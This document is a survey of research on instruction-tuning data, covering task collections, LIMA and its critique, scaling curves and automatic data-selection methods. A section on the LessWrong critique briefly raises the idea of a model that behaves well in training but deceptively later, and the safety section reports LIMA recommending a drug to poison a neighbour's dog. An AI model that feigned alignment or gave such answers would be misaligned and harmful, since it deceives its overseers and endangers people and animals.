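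More tasks can partly make up for a smaller model. Wang and colleagues trained T5-large on 757 tasks and it scored 48.0, while a model about four times the size scored 48.4 after training on 128 tasks. The smaller model needed about six times as many tasks, but it takes less compute to run.

In 2021, Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks, and they suggested that the training tasks had used up all of the models' capacity. But Wang and colleagues' tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 54.3 on their test, while an untuned T5 with 11 billion scored 30.2. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't always harm small models, and the harm Wei and colleagues saw must have depended on their particular models or data.

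### Why the number of tasks is a poor guide

More training tasks do not always produce a better model. Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on the original FLAN data, which has 62 tasks, and on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has roughly 1,600. On MMLU without solved examples in the prompt, the model scored 41.4 after training on FLAN and 35.6 after training on Super-NaturalInstructions. The FLAN-trained model also did better on the other nine measures they report.

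They then mixed all their sources in equal proportions and left out one at a time. Super-NaturalInstructions supplies 1,556 of the 1,836 tasks in Flan 2022, or 85 percent, yet leaving it out lowered the MMLU score only from 47.3 to 46.8. Leaving out the part of T0's data that FLAN lacks lowered the score to 44.7. Longpre and colleagues cite another group's suggestion that the unusual prompt format of Super-NaturalInstructions limits its value on other tests. They also caution against expecting further gains from adding tasks beyond 1,800 without attention to quality and diversity.

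The way a collection presents its tasks also matters. Longpre and colleagues trained on prompts with and without solved examples, and included answers with written-out reasoning. They reversed some tasks, for instance by giving the model an answer and asking for the question, and they adjusted how often each source appeared. Removing these features one at a time had the following effect, in percent, on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult BIG-bench tasks:

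| Training data | MMLU, no solved examples | MMLU, solved examples | BBH, no solved examples | BBH, solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
| No prompts with solved examples | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 30.8 |
| No written-out reasoning | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 30.0 |
| No reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 18.4 | 24.2 |
| No balancing of sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 15.1 | 24.3 |

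Reversing a task creates a new one from existing examples, and it raised the MMLU score by 8.6 points when prompts contained no solved examples. Balancing raised the same score by 4.9 points without adding any tasks, examples or wordings. Choices like these can easily matter more than a few hundred extra tasks.

Longpre and colleagues put the most stress on mixing training prompts that include solved examples with prompts that don't. They report that including solved examples in just 10 percent of training prompts improves results on prompts without them by over 2 percent, and they claim in the abstract that mixing helps "in all settings". Their table does not fully support this. Training only on prompts without solved examples gave a slightly better score on BBH when the test prompts had none either, and a better score on a set of reasoning tasks, 38.9 compared with 35.8. The benefit is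 much clearer for test prompts that contain solved examples, where scores on all five measures fall by 5 to 14 points when training leaves such prompts out.

Wang and colleagues' results help explain why. On test prompts that contained a definition, their model trained only on definitions scored 45.0, one trained only on prompts with two solved examples scored 22.4, and one trained on definitions and examples together scored 42.1. A tuned model learns to use the kinds of prompt it was trained on, so a collection with one kind of prompt produces a narrower model than its number of tasks would suggest.

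### From task collections to current practice

More recent open training sets contain fewer examples than Flan 2022 but draw on a wider range of sources. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tülu 2, from 2023, was trained on 326,000 examples and Tülu 3, from 2024, on 939,000. The training data for both is public, and the teams had reduced it from pools of several million examples.

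Later instruction sets reuse the early task collections. The pool behind Tülu 2 has 5.8 million examples, most of them from FLAN and from OpenOrca, in which GPT models answer FLAN tasks with their reasoning written out. The rest includes conversations from ShareGPT and machine-written programming exercises.

Ivison and colleagues used this pool to test how much the number of examples matters. They tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on different selections and averaged its scores over seven tests. One of the seven was AlpacaEval, with its open requests and model judge:

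| Selection from the pool | Examples | Average of seven tests | AlpacaEval alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | 40.7 | 15.1 |
| Random | 326,000 | 44.5 | 33.9 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 326,000 | 47.5 | 43.2 |
| Tülu 2, chosen by people | 326,000 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Best automatic method | 326,000 | 50.9 | 45.6 |

Training on the whole pool of 5.8 million examples gave an average of about 51. The plain random samples have roughly the same mix as the pool, so they differ from it almost only in size. More data helped a great deal in this comparison, and the last increase, to 18 times as many examples, added about 6 points.

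But the pool is very uneven, and a random sample contains few examples from its smaller sources. Balancing the sources recovered almost half of those 6 points without enlarging the sample, and the best automatic selection recovered all 6 with 6 percent of the data. The full pool also meant 18 times as much training, which may have helped by itself. Scale seems to help here largely by making careful selection less necessary, since a large enough pool includes some examples of every kind.

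For Tülu 3, however, careful mixing by people showed no advantage on the same tests, with nearly a million examples. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, the official set averaged 73.3, while random samples of equal size from its pool averaged 74.6, or 74.7 when balanced across sources. The differences are small, and the seven tests cover only some of what a general assistant has to do.

Lambert, writing in September 2026, says that large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks. Soon after ChatGPT's release, he says, the state of the art was human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples, such as No Robots. He estimates that a model needs around a million prompts to become an excellent starting point for later training, and says that beyond this "returns diminish quickly". That fits Ivison and colleagues' finding that more than a million well-chosen examples beat the whole pool.

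Lambert makes an exception for narrow uses such as chat, where small, focused sets can do well if the model does not have to learn harder skills such as mathematics or programming. He adds that later training stages can repair some of the damage from noisy instruction data, so a developer who plans such stages has less reason to perfect the instruction data.

### Do better benchmark scores mean better answers?

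Critics can object that the early experiments rewarded models for learning the format of academic tests. Most of the tasks had short answers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own collection. FLAN's training cut off answers at 256 tokens. People who ask an assistant for advice or a draft letter want a different kind of answer.

Good evidence supports this objection. When Wang and colleagues gave T0 their own style of prompt, it scored 32.3, barely above the untuned T5 model's 30.2. Copying the answer from one of the solved examples in the prompt would have scored 28.5. They suspect that T0 did badly because its training prompts looked so different from theirs. If a new style of prompt can remove most of the benefit on academic tasks, the benefit may not carry over to conversation.

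Ivison and colleagues' random samples show a similar pattern. With 326,000 examples, the model trained on the sample dominated by FLAN and OpenOrca scored 52.2 on MMLU, compared with 51.5 for the model trained on the balanced sample. But it scored more than 9 points lower on AlpacaEval, so a developer who looked only at MMLU would have picked the worse model for chat.

Defenders of large collections can reply that tuning on tasks does help with open requests. Longpre and colleagues cite Chung and colleagues' work as evidence that it can produce answers people prefer, even without training on human feedback. Defenders can also argue that part of the gap may reflect a style that the judge scores highly, since Ivison and colleagues note that AlpacaEval scores improve with training on text from GPT models.

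The better reply is that the objection concerns a training set's contents, not its size. When Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples for their similarity to Arena-Hard, a set of demanding chat requests, the AlpacaEval score rose to 59.4, above Tülu 2's 54.4, and the average over all seven tests was still 50.4. A large set can therefore serve both purposes, but it does not always. The same method applied to the Tülu 3 pool gave the best AlpacaEval score, 84.5, but cut the average to 67.3, with the heaviest losses on two reading tests that require short answers. Some of those losses may also come from format, since a model that has learned to write full, conversational replies will lose marks on such tests.

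## Evidence for training on about a thousand curated examples

A thousand well-chosen examples can be enough to turn a base model into a good chat model. In *LIMA* (NeurIPS 2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without preference learning or reinforcement learning. Human raters often liked the tuned model's answers as much as those of commercial assistants. The training set and the model are both called LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment".

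The experiment is weaker evidence that more data of the same quality would not help, because it did not include a large, carefully curated set for comparison. Later work found that such sets do better.

### What the thousand examples contain

The first four columns below come from the paper, with lengths in tokens. The last column follows from them.

| Source | Examples | Average prompt | Average answer | Share of answer tokens |
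|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 119 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit, r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 236 | 92 | 1% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 | 10% |

According to the paper's introduction, the researchers wrote 250 examples by hand, but the table gives only 200. The other 50 come from Super-NaturalInstructions, one from each of 50 text-generation tasks, and the researchers slightly edited some of these examples. Later work, including *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), repeats the figure of 250.

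The hand-written answers are also a smaller part of the training than their number suggests. They supply about a tenth of the answer tokens, while 200 wikiHow articles supply about half. (The wikiHow share was probably a little lower in practice, because the training program cut off texts at 2,048 tokens.)

Most of the curation was automatic. Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer sites, and Zhou and colleagues sampled across them fairly evenly so that the big programming sites would not dominate. Within each site they took the highest-rated questions and the top answer to each, provided the answer had a score of at least 10. They then discarded answers that

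- were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096;
- used the first person;
- referred to other answers.

The researchers removed links and images but kept lists and code. For wikiHow, they picked a category at random, then an article within it, and used the title as the prompt and the article as the answer. Reddit users tend to vote for jokes, so the researchers picked stories and poems by hand from the most popular posts.

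The researchers based their own prompts on their interests and those of their friends. They gave their answers a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it, because early experiments suggested that this helped. Thirteen of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, and in the answers to these the researchers refused all or part of the request and explained why.

### Training and choosing the model

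Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 32 examples. As training went on, the model's perplexity on held-out text got worse, which normally means that a model is memorising its examples, but its answers got better. They therefore could not use perplexity to decide when to stop training, as is usually done.

They therefore used 50 held-out prompts to choose a saved copy of the model by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, after roughly 160 to 310 updates. This choice added some human supervision beyond the 1,000 examples, and the same group of researchers had written both the held-out prompts and the training prompts.

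### What the human study found

The test used 300 new prompts. A second group of researchers wrote 230 of them, and 70 came from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. Zhou and colleagues admit that the two groups of researchers had significant contact beforehand, so the test prompts may resemble the training prompts more than a stranger's requests would.

Each model wrote one answer per prompt. Crowdworkers saw LIMA's answer next to a competitor's and chose whether one was significantly better or neither was. The competitors were the versions available in April 2023 of GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, along with a LLaMA 65B that the researchers had tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The results, in percent, were:

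| Competitor | LIMA better | Neither | Competitor better | LIMA equal or better | Competitor equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 74 | 47 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 65 | 56 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 58 | 67 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 46 | 76 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 43 | 82 |

The abstract gives the fifth-column figures for GPT-4, Bard and DaVinci003. It says LIMA's answers were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. That is accurate, but more than half of those cases were ties. Counted the same way, GPT-4 was equal or better in 82 percent of cases. Raters also preferred Bard to LIMA more often than the reverse, although LIMA's figure against Bard, which includes ties, is 58 percent.

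LIMA beat DaVinci003 by 44 percent to 35 percent. But with 300 prompts and one verdict on each, the nine-point lead has a margin of error of about ten points, so it could be due to chance. LIMA's lead over Alpaca is far too large to be due to chance.

The Alpaca result is also the most useful, because both models started from the same base model. It shows that 1,000 curated examples can beat 52,000 unchecked, machine-written ones. But the two sets also differ in length, style and accuracy, so the result doesn't show how LIMA would compare with a model trained on 52,000 curated examples.

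Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half of them excellent, and only six failed to meet the prompt's requirements. Most of the 50 prompts had a training example in a related format, so the researchers added more prompts that didn't, for a total of 20 unfamiliar ones. Four of the answers to these failed and nine were excellent. These rates are similar to those for the original 50, though 20 answers are too few to rule out a real difference.

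### What a few extra examples added

LIMA's original training set contained no multi-turn conversations. The researchers held ten live conversations with the model, and in six of them it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. They then added 30 conversations, 10 they wrote and 20 they adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and trained the model again from the start. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent.

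A few examples also improved structured answers. In early tests, the model struggled when a prompt specified the parts an answer should have. Adding six examples with such requirements to the training set enabled it to write a marketing plan with the requested headings, even though the set contained no marketing plans.

Thirty conversations probably could not teach a model to converse unless pretraining had already given it most of what it needed. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that pretraining supplies nearly all knowledge and skill and that tuning mainly teaches style and format. The results also show a practical weakness of small sets, which is that if a thousand examples lack one kind of request, the model may handle it badly until somebody notices the gap.

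### Variety, quality and quantity

Zhou and colleagues then varied the training data to find out why the small set worked. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on at least 2,000 examples, because training was less stable with 1,000. The model wrote five answers to each test prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded their helpfulness from 1 to 6.

To test the effect of prompt variety, they compared training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with training on 2,000 from wikiHow. Both sources have good answers, but every wikiHow prompt asks how to do something. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher. The researchers acknowledge that the sources also differ in other ways. For example, the wikiHow answers are more than three times as long and read like articles.

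One experiment tested the effect of quality by comparing training on the filtered Stack Exchange examples with training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Filtering raised the grade by 0.5 points, a tenth of the scale's range. "Quality" here meant what the filters selected for, which was largely length and an impersonal style, as well as high votes. The filters removed every answer under 1,200 characters, and the grader was told to reserve the top grade for detailed answers with an easy layout, such as headings or bullet points. Some of the half-point gain may therefore reflect the grader's instructions.

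Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, complain that the term "high-quality" is often left vague. They sorted examples by several simple measures and trained separate models on the low, middle and high scorers, with about the same number of tokens in each group. The response ratio, which reflects how much of an example is answer, best predicted the results. But Zhou and colleagues got better results from Stack Exchange than from wikiHow, even though, judging by average lengths, a Stack Exchange example is about 82 percent answer and a wikiHow example more than 99 percent. A high ratio evidently can't make up for prompts that are all alike, as wikiHow's are.

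To test the effect of quantity, Zhou and colleagues kept doubling the filtered Stack Exchange set until it was 16 times its original size, but the grades did not improve. This is the paper's most direct evidence against scale, though all the extra examples came from the same source and passed through the same filters. The result matches what Wang and colleagues found when they added examples without adding tasks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the variety of the prompts, as long as the answers stay good. That leaves open whether a larger, more varied set would do better than LIMA.

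### The critique on LessWrong

*MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the LIMA paper "straightforwardly misleading". It objects to the way the paper's abstract counts ties, and it also estimates how often LIMA would win if raters had to choose. The estimate assumes that the strength of raters' preferences follows a bell curve, with ties in a band around zero. On that assumption, LIMA would beat GPT-4 in 29 percent of cases, Bard in 45 percent and DaVinci003 in 54 percent. Dropping the ties instead gives 24, 44 and 56 percent.

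The critic mainly objects that the paper has no benchmark results. Raters can say which answer they like better, but they may not notice that a medical claim is false or that a program doesn't run. The critic says other researchers would have used benchmarks such as MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods.

Some commenters disagreed. One pointed out that MMLU and HellaSwag measure capability, which this kind of training is unlikely to improve, so scores on them would be weak evidence of whether the tuning had worked. The critic agreed that they don't test alignment and said they were only examples of standard tests. Another commenter thought the critique "a bit overstated" and trusted human ratings more than most benchmarks, since models may have seen the test questions in training and many are flawed. GPT-4 was also the best model available at the time, so even losing to it fairly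 often was a respectable result for such a simple method.

*LIMIT* (Jha, 2023) tested two other base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, with training sets of 1,000 to 60,000 examples. Between 1,000 and 6,000 examples were enough for good performance on both traditional benchmarks and tests with a model judge. A mixture of textbook-style and open-ended questions worked best across the two kinds of test. This weakens the suspicion that models trained on small sets only look good to raters, although it doesn't show how LIMA itself would have scored.

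The critic also disputes the inference from the results to the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues reason that if tuning mainly teaches style, then a small set should be able to tune a model "sufficiently". The critic argues that small sets cannot do this, so the hypothesis is false. The logic is valid, but the critic's evidence is mostly that the published results are thin and unimpressive, which is far from showing that small sets fail. As the critic concedes, the paper never defines "sufficiently", so the standard might be as low as safe answers 80 percent of the time.

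Success with a small set does not establish the hypothesis either. Raters may have liked LIMA's answers because the test prompts required few of the skills that tuning might teach, such as solving difficult mathematics problems.

The critic also offers a theoretical argument and calls it idiosyncratic. A base model has learned to imitate harmful and deceptive writers along with helpful ones. Any set of good answers could have come from either a helpful writer or a deceptive one who behaves well until some later moment, so training on these answers cannot rule out the deceptive writer. A commenter replied that eliminating bad answers is not part of the hypothesis. The argument also has little to do with the number of examples, because a million good answers would fit the deceptive writer just as well as a thousand. It is an objection to relying on supervised examples at all, and the critic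 thinks reinforcement learning could avoid the problem.

### Safety and robustness

LIMA responded safely to 80 percent of the thirty sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address but recommended a drug to a user who wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the malicious intent was implicit.

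The 80 percent rate may be better than expected from a training set with only 13 examples of refusal, but it would still be poor for a public product. With only 30 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 90 percent. The critic objects that the researchers wrote most of these prompts themselves and did not give them to the other five models, so nobody can say whether 80 percent was good for the time.

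The critic's stronger point is that average preference is the wrong measure of safety. If a chatbot usually gives slightly better answers than its rival but abuses the user one time in ten, raters may still prefer it overall. Developers used human feedback partly to prevent such failures, and a study in which raters pick the better of two answers will largely miss that benefit.

Zhou and colleagues admit that LIMA is less robust than commercial products. They write that it usually answers well, but an unlucky random sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response. Their main study could not measure robustness because it used one wording of each prompt and one answer from each model. LIMA's results are therefore no evidence that training on a thousand examples keeps a model's answers consistent when someone rewords a request. They also note that writing such examples takes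 a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up.

### What happens when good data keeps growing

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found a cheaper way to get good examples, so they could test whether having more of them helps. Five of the eight researchers, including Zhou, had also worked on LIMA.

Their method starts from answers and works back to instructions:

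1. They took 3,200 highly rated examples from Open Assistant, a public set written by volunteers, as seed data.
2. They trained a LLaMA model on these examples in reverse, so that it learned to produce an instruction from an answer.
3. They gave this model about 502,000 passages from web pages, and it wrote an instruction that each passage might answer.
4. A second model, trained on the seed data in the normal direction, rated every pair on a five-point scale.
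5. They trained a better model on the seed data and the highest-rated pairs, and used it to rate all the pairs again.

The second round of rating left 41,821 pairs in the top category and 195,043 in a broader one. Li and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter models on samples of increasing size. Adding unfiltered pairs did not help, but performance kept improving with more pairs from the filtered sets, and at 40,000 examples it had not levelled off for either the 7-billion or the 65-billion model. Answer length doesn't explain this difference, since the unfiltered answers were slightly longer on average than those in the top category.

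To compare datasets, Li and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for each one:

$$w=\alpha\log N+C$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $w$ is the win rate, the percentage of prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to DaVinci003's. $C$ sets the level of the curve and $\alpha$ sets how fast it rises. Each doubling of the data raises $w$ by $\alpha\log 2$ points.

The printed formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, which affects the size of the gain. For the researchers' own data, $\alpha$ is 6.95. If the logarithm is natural, each doubling adds $6.95\times0.693\approx4.8$ points, so going from 3,200 examples to 25,600 (three doublings) would add about 14 points. If the base is 10, each doubling adds only 2.1 points, and the same increase would add about 6.

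The base makes no difference to the order of the datasets, because changing it multiplies every $\alpha$ by the same number:

| Dataset | Source of the answers | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback (Li and colleagues) | Volunteers and filtered web text | 6.95 |
| WizardLLM | OpenAI models | 5.69 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-4 | 5.40 |
| Vicuna | OpenAI models | 4.53 |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 4.43 |
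| LIMA | Forums and researchers | 2.86 |
| Alpaca | An earlier OpenAI model | 1.99 |
| FLAN v2 | Academic datasets | 0.22 |

More FLAN data made almost no difference to open-ended answers, while improving the answers in Alpaca made each extra example far more useful. However, the judge was GPT-4, which may have favoured data written by GPT-4. LIMA's low $\alpha$ also calls for caution, because the set has only 1,000 examples and the curve can therefore rest on only a few small samples. In addition, $\alpha$ measures how fast a model improves with more data, not how good it is.

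The tests of finished models point the same way. These three all started from LLaMA 65B, and none of them learned from the output of a stronger model:

| Model | Training examples | Win rate against DaVinci003 |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | 62.7 |
| Guanaco | 9,000 | 71.8 |
| Humpback | 45,000 | 83.7 |

The datasets differ in content, so size alone may not explain the 21-point gap between LIMA and Humpback. Still, the result suggests that a model can benefit from more than a thousand examples.

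Li and colleagues contrast their finding with LIMA's, but both can be right. Zhou and colleagues added more examples only from Stack Exchange, while Li and colleagues drew on the whole web and report that the new pairs added less common kinds of task to the seed data. Combining the seed data with the web pairs worked best. On their own, the filtered web pairs did no better than the seed data, which was already in the style of an assistant.

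The filtering was also imprecise. One of the researchers had marked 20 percent of a sample of 250 pairs as high quality. When the improved model picked pairs from this sample, about half of its picks were among those the researcher had marked. If the sample is typical, almost half of the "high-quality" training data fell short of that researcher's standard, yet adding the data still helped. A large set apparently doesn't need to be curated as carefully as LIMA, provided that most of the worst examples are removed.

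Filtering doesn't always help, though. *IKS-Instruct* (2026) describes a multilingual dataset on Indian knowledge systems that went through several versions. The largest and noisiest version, with 20,000 pairs, was no better than a more moderate earlier one, but cutting the data to 7,130 curated pairs did not by itself raise the judge's scores either.

### Training settings can reverse the result

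Researchers usually judge a dataset by the model it produces, but the model also depends on how they train it. In *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) tested whether changing the training method could change which of two datasets looks better. They compared LIMA with Alpaca-longest, the 1,000 longest examples in Alpaca. An earlier study had found Alpaca-longest to be better.

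They trained Llama-2-7B on both datasets with all 16 combinations of two common values for each of four settings, which were the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the schedule for lowering that rate, the batch size and the number of epochs. GPT-4o compared the answers on three sets of test prompts.

Alpaca-longest came out ahead with five of the combinations of settings that Moon and colleagues list, and LIMA came out ahead with two others. They found similar variation with Mistral-7B. A researcher who tested only one combination could therefore have reported either result.

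Both models did worse with the two combinations of settings that favoured LIMA than with the study's baseline settings, and the model trained on Alpaca-longest declined more. Moon and colleagues recommend comparing datasets at the best settings found for each. When they did this, Alpaca-longest was arguably better, in line with the earlier study. If that is right, selecting machine-written data by a simple rule can work as well as LIMA's careful curation, or better.

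Their survey of earlier studies found that some results were probably misleading because training was too short. Most of the studies that trained Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 examples used three epochs, often in batches of 128, which gives about 23 updates. LIMA's 65-billion-parameter model received at least 150. In their own tests, training for 15 epochs worked much better than training for three. With a fixed number of epochs, a larger dataset also gets more updates, so a small one can look inadequate only because the model trained on it too briefly.

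## Choosing training examples automatically

Choosing examples by hand, as the LIMA team partly did, is impractical for a pool of millions. A program can choose them instead, but someone must first define "quality" as a number it can compute. Researchers have tried many such numbers, including grades from another model, answer length, and similarity to a target task. Many looked useful on small pools, but on large pools most have done no better than picking at random, and some have done much worse.

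### Grades from another model

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT grade the accuracy of every answer in the Alpaca set from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples out of 52,002 that scored at least 4.5, and trained LLaMA models on them with Alpaca's original settings. With GPT-4 as the judge, these models beat models trained on the full set or on about 9,000 random examples. Three people also compared answers from the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on the filtered set beat the one trained on the full set 63 times and lost 33 times, and the rest were ties.

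On MMLU, however, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.8 after training on the filtered set, 40.9 after training on the full set, and 36.9 after training on the random set. All the models trained for the same number of epochs, so the model trained on the full set also received more than five times as many updates. The extra training may have helped more than the discarded examples themselves.

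Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, found that ChatGPT gives similar scores to most examples when it grades them one at a time. Their method, DEITA, therefore grades several versions of an example together:

1. ChatGPT makes each of 2,000 Alpaca instructions more complex, five times over, which gives six versions of each.
2. ChatGPT sees the six versions side by side, ranks them and scores them.
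3. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trains on these scores until it can predict the complexity of any instruction.
4. The same procedure, applied to answers, produces a second model that predicts quality.
5. A program multiplies the two predictions, sorts the pool by the result and works down the list, skipping examples too similar to ones it has already chosen.

The paper states the rule for the last step backwards. As written, the rule keeps an example if its "distance" to the nearest example already chosen is below 0.9, which would favour near-duplicates unless the number is really a similarity.

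Liu and colleagues tested each score separately by picking 6,000 examples from a strong pool of about 300,000 and a weaker one of 100,000. They trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each selection and measured its MT-Bench score, which runs from 1 to 10:

| How the 6,000 examples were picked | Strong pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT's grade for accuracy, from a sample of 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
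| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| DEITA's quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| DEITA's complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |

The full method reached 6.46 on the strong pool. On the weaker pool, counting the tokens in each answer worked almost as well as the trained quality scorer. The AlpaGasus method did worse than random selection on both pools. Small gaps deserve little weight because random selection from the weaker pool scored 4.93 in this comparison but 4.34 in the paper's experiment on variety. Unless the set-ups differed, chance alone can move a score by half a point.

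Models trained on 3,000 examples chosen by the full method did about as well as models trained on all 300,000. As Liu and colleagues selected more examples, scores rose and then fell. They take this as a sign that even a strong pool contains only a limited amount of good data.

### The longest answers

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, ignored content altogether and kept the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. Most of these had a grade of 3.5 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the AlpaGasus filter would have thrown them out. Yet GPT-4 preferred the model trained on them to one trained on the 1,000 examples with the highest grades. Against a model trained on LIMA, it won 46.3 percent of comparisons and lost 28.3 percent. (Moon and colleagues later found that the winner of this contest depends on the training settings.)

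Model judges tend to favour long answers, so a model that has learned to write at length could win without being any better. Zhao and colleagues checked whether this explained the wins of their model trained on the longest examples. The LIMA model lost to it despite writing answers of similar length, so length cannot easily explain that result. When they prevented the models trained on ordinary or highly graded Alpaca data from ending an answer before 150 tokens, the judges still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. People told to ignore length also preferred it to the model trained on all of Alpaca, in 71 percent of 425 comparisons.

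Zhao and colleagues overstate this evidence when they call it conclusive. A model that has to keep writing may only add padding, people cannot simply set aside a preference for detail, and the human study did not include LIMA. With Llama-2-7B, the lead over LIMA on MT-Bench was only 3.96 to 3.95, and LIMA did better on a set of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. The results do show that length is a good filter for Alpaca, where many answers are very short.

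Rewriting the answers helped much more than selecting them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, training on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples instead of the full dataset raised the win rate from 2.7 to 3.2 percent. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticise and rewrite those 1,000 answers before training, the win rate rose to 6.0 percent, even though the trained model's answers became slightly shorter.

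### How much the instruction helps

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD), from *From Quantity to Quality* (2023), needs no outside grader. The model first trains briefly on a small, varied sample. A program then uses it to compute the average loss per token on each answer $A$, once with the question $Q$ in the prompt and once without:

$$\text{IFD}(Q,A)=\frac{L(A\mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

If adding the question lowers the loss on the answer from 2.0 to 1.0, the IFD is 0.5. If the loss falls only to 1.8, the IFD is 0.9. The method keeps the examples with high scores, on the theory that the model has most to learn from instructions it cannot yet use well. But an answer that has nothing to do with its question will also score close to 1.

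The formula varies between papers. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses a ratio of perplexities instead of losses, which can reverse the order of two examples. Suppose including the question lowers the loss on a hard answer from 4 to 3, and on an easy one from 1 to 0.6. The loss ratio is 0.75 for the hard answer and 0.60 for the easy one, so the hard answer ranks higher. The order reverses with perplexity, where the ratios are 0.37 and 0.67.

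In tests by Liu and colleagues, IFD scored 5.91 on the strong pool, about the same as random choice, but only 2.46 on the weaker one. Picking the answers with the highest perplexity scored lower, at 4.06 and 1.89, because answers that a model predicts very poorly are typically very short.

### Similarity to a target task

These scores are the same whatever the model will be used for. LESS and RDS+ instead select training examples that resemble a few examples of the target task.

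*LESS* (2024) defines resemblance by the effect on training. Each example has a gradient, which lists how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters. Two examples with similar gradients therefore push the model in the same direction. As *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) explains, the method works as follows:

1. Train the model briefly on a random part of the pool and save several copies along the way.
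2. For each copy, compute the gradient of every target example and the update that the optimiser would make for every candidate.
3. Compress these very long lists of numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between them.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each candidate and each target example, and add up the results over the saved copies, with a weight for each copy.

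Computing the gradients is slow. The LESS paper reports that it took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor, but selecting the examples afterwards took less than a minute.

RDS+, a method that Ivison and colleagues developed from earlier work, only requires the model to read each example. It takes the hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_L$ from the last layer, one for each of the example's $L$ tokens, and averages them with weights that grow along the text:

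$$e=\sum_{i=1}^{L}w_i h_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{i}{1+2+\dots+L}$$

In a text of four tokens, the hidden states are weighted 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because their hidden states reflect everything before them. The program uses cosine similarity to compare each candidate's weighted average with that of each target example. It then cycles through the target examples, selecting the most similar remaining candidate for each, until the training set is full.

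### A pool of 5.8 million examples

Most of these methods came from experiments with pools of 50,000 to 300,000 examples. Ivison and colleagues tested several of them on the Tülu 2 pool of 5.8 million and on a random sample of 200,000 from it. For each of seven benchmarks, each method picked 10,000 examples, and the researchers trained a separate Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on the selection. The average scores were:

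| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million | Uses target examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | Yes |
| Embedding model GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 | Yes |
| Embedding model NV | 42.7 | 41.6 | Yes |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | Yes |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | No |
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | No |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | No |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | No |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | No |

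(The embedding models are separate programs that turn a text into a list of numbers for comparison.)

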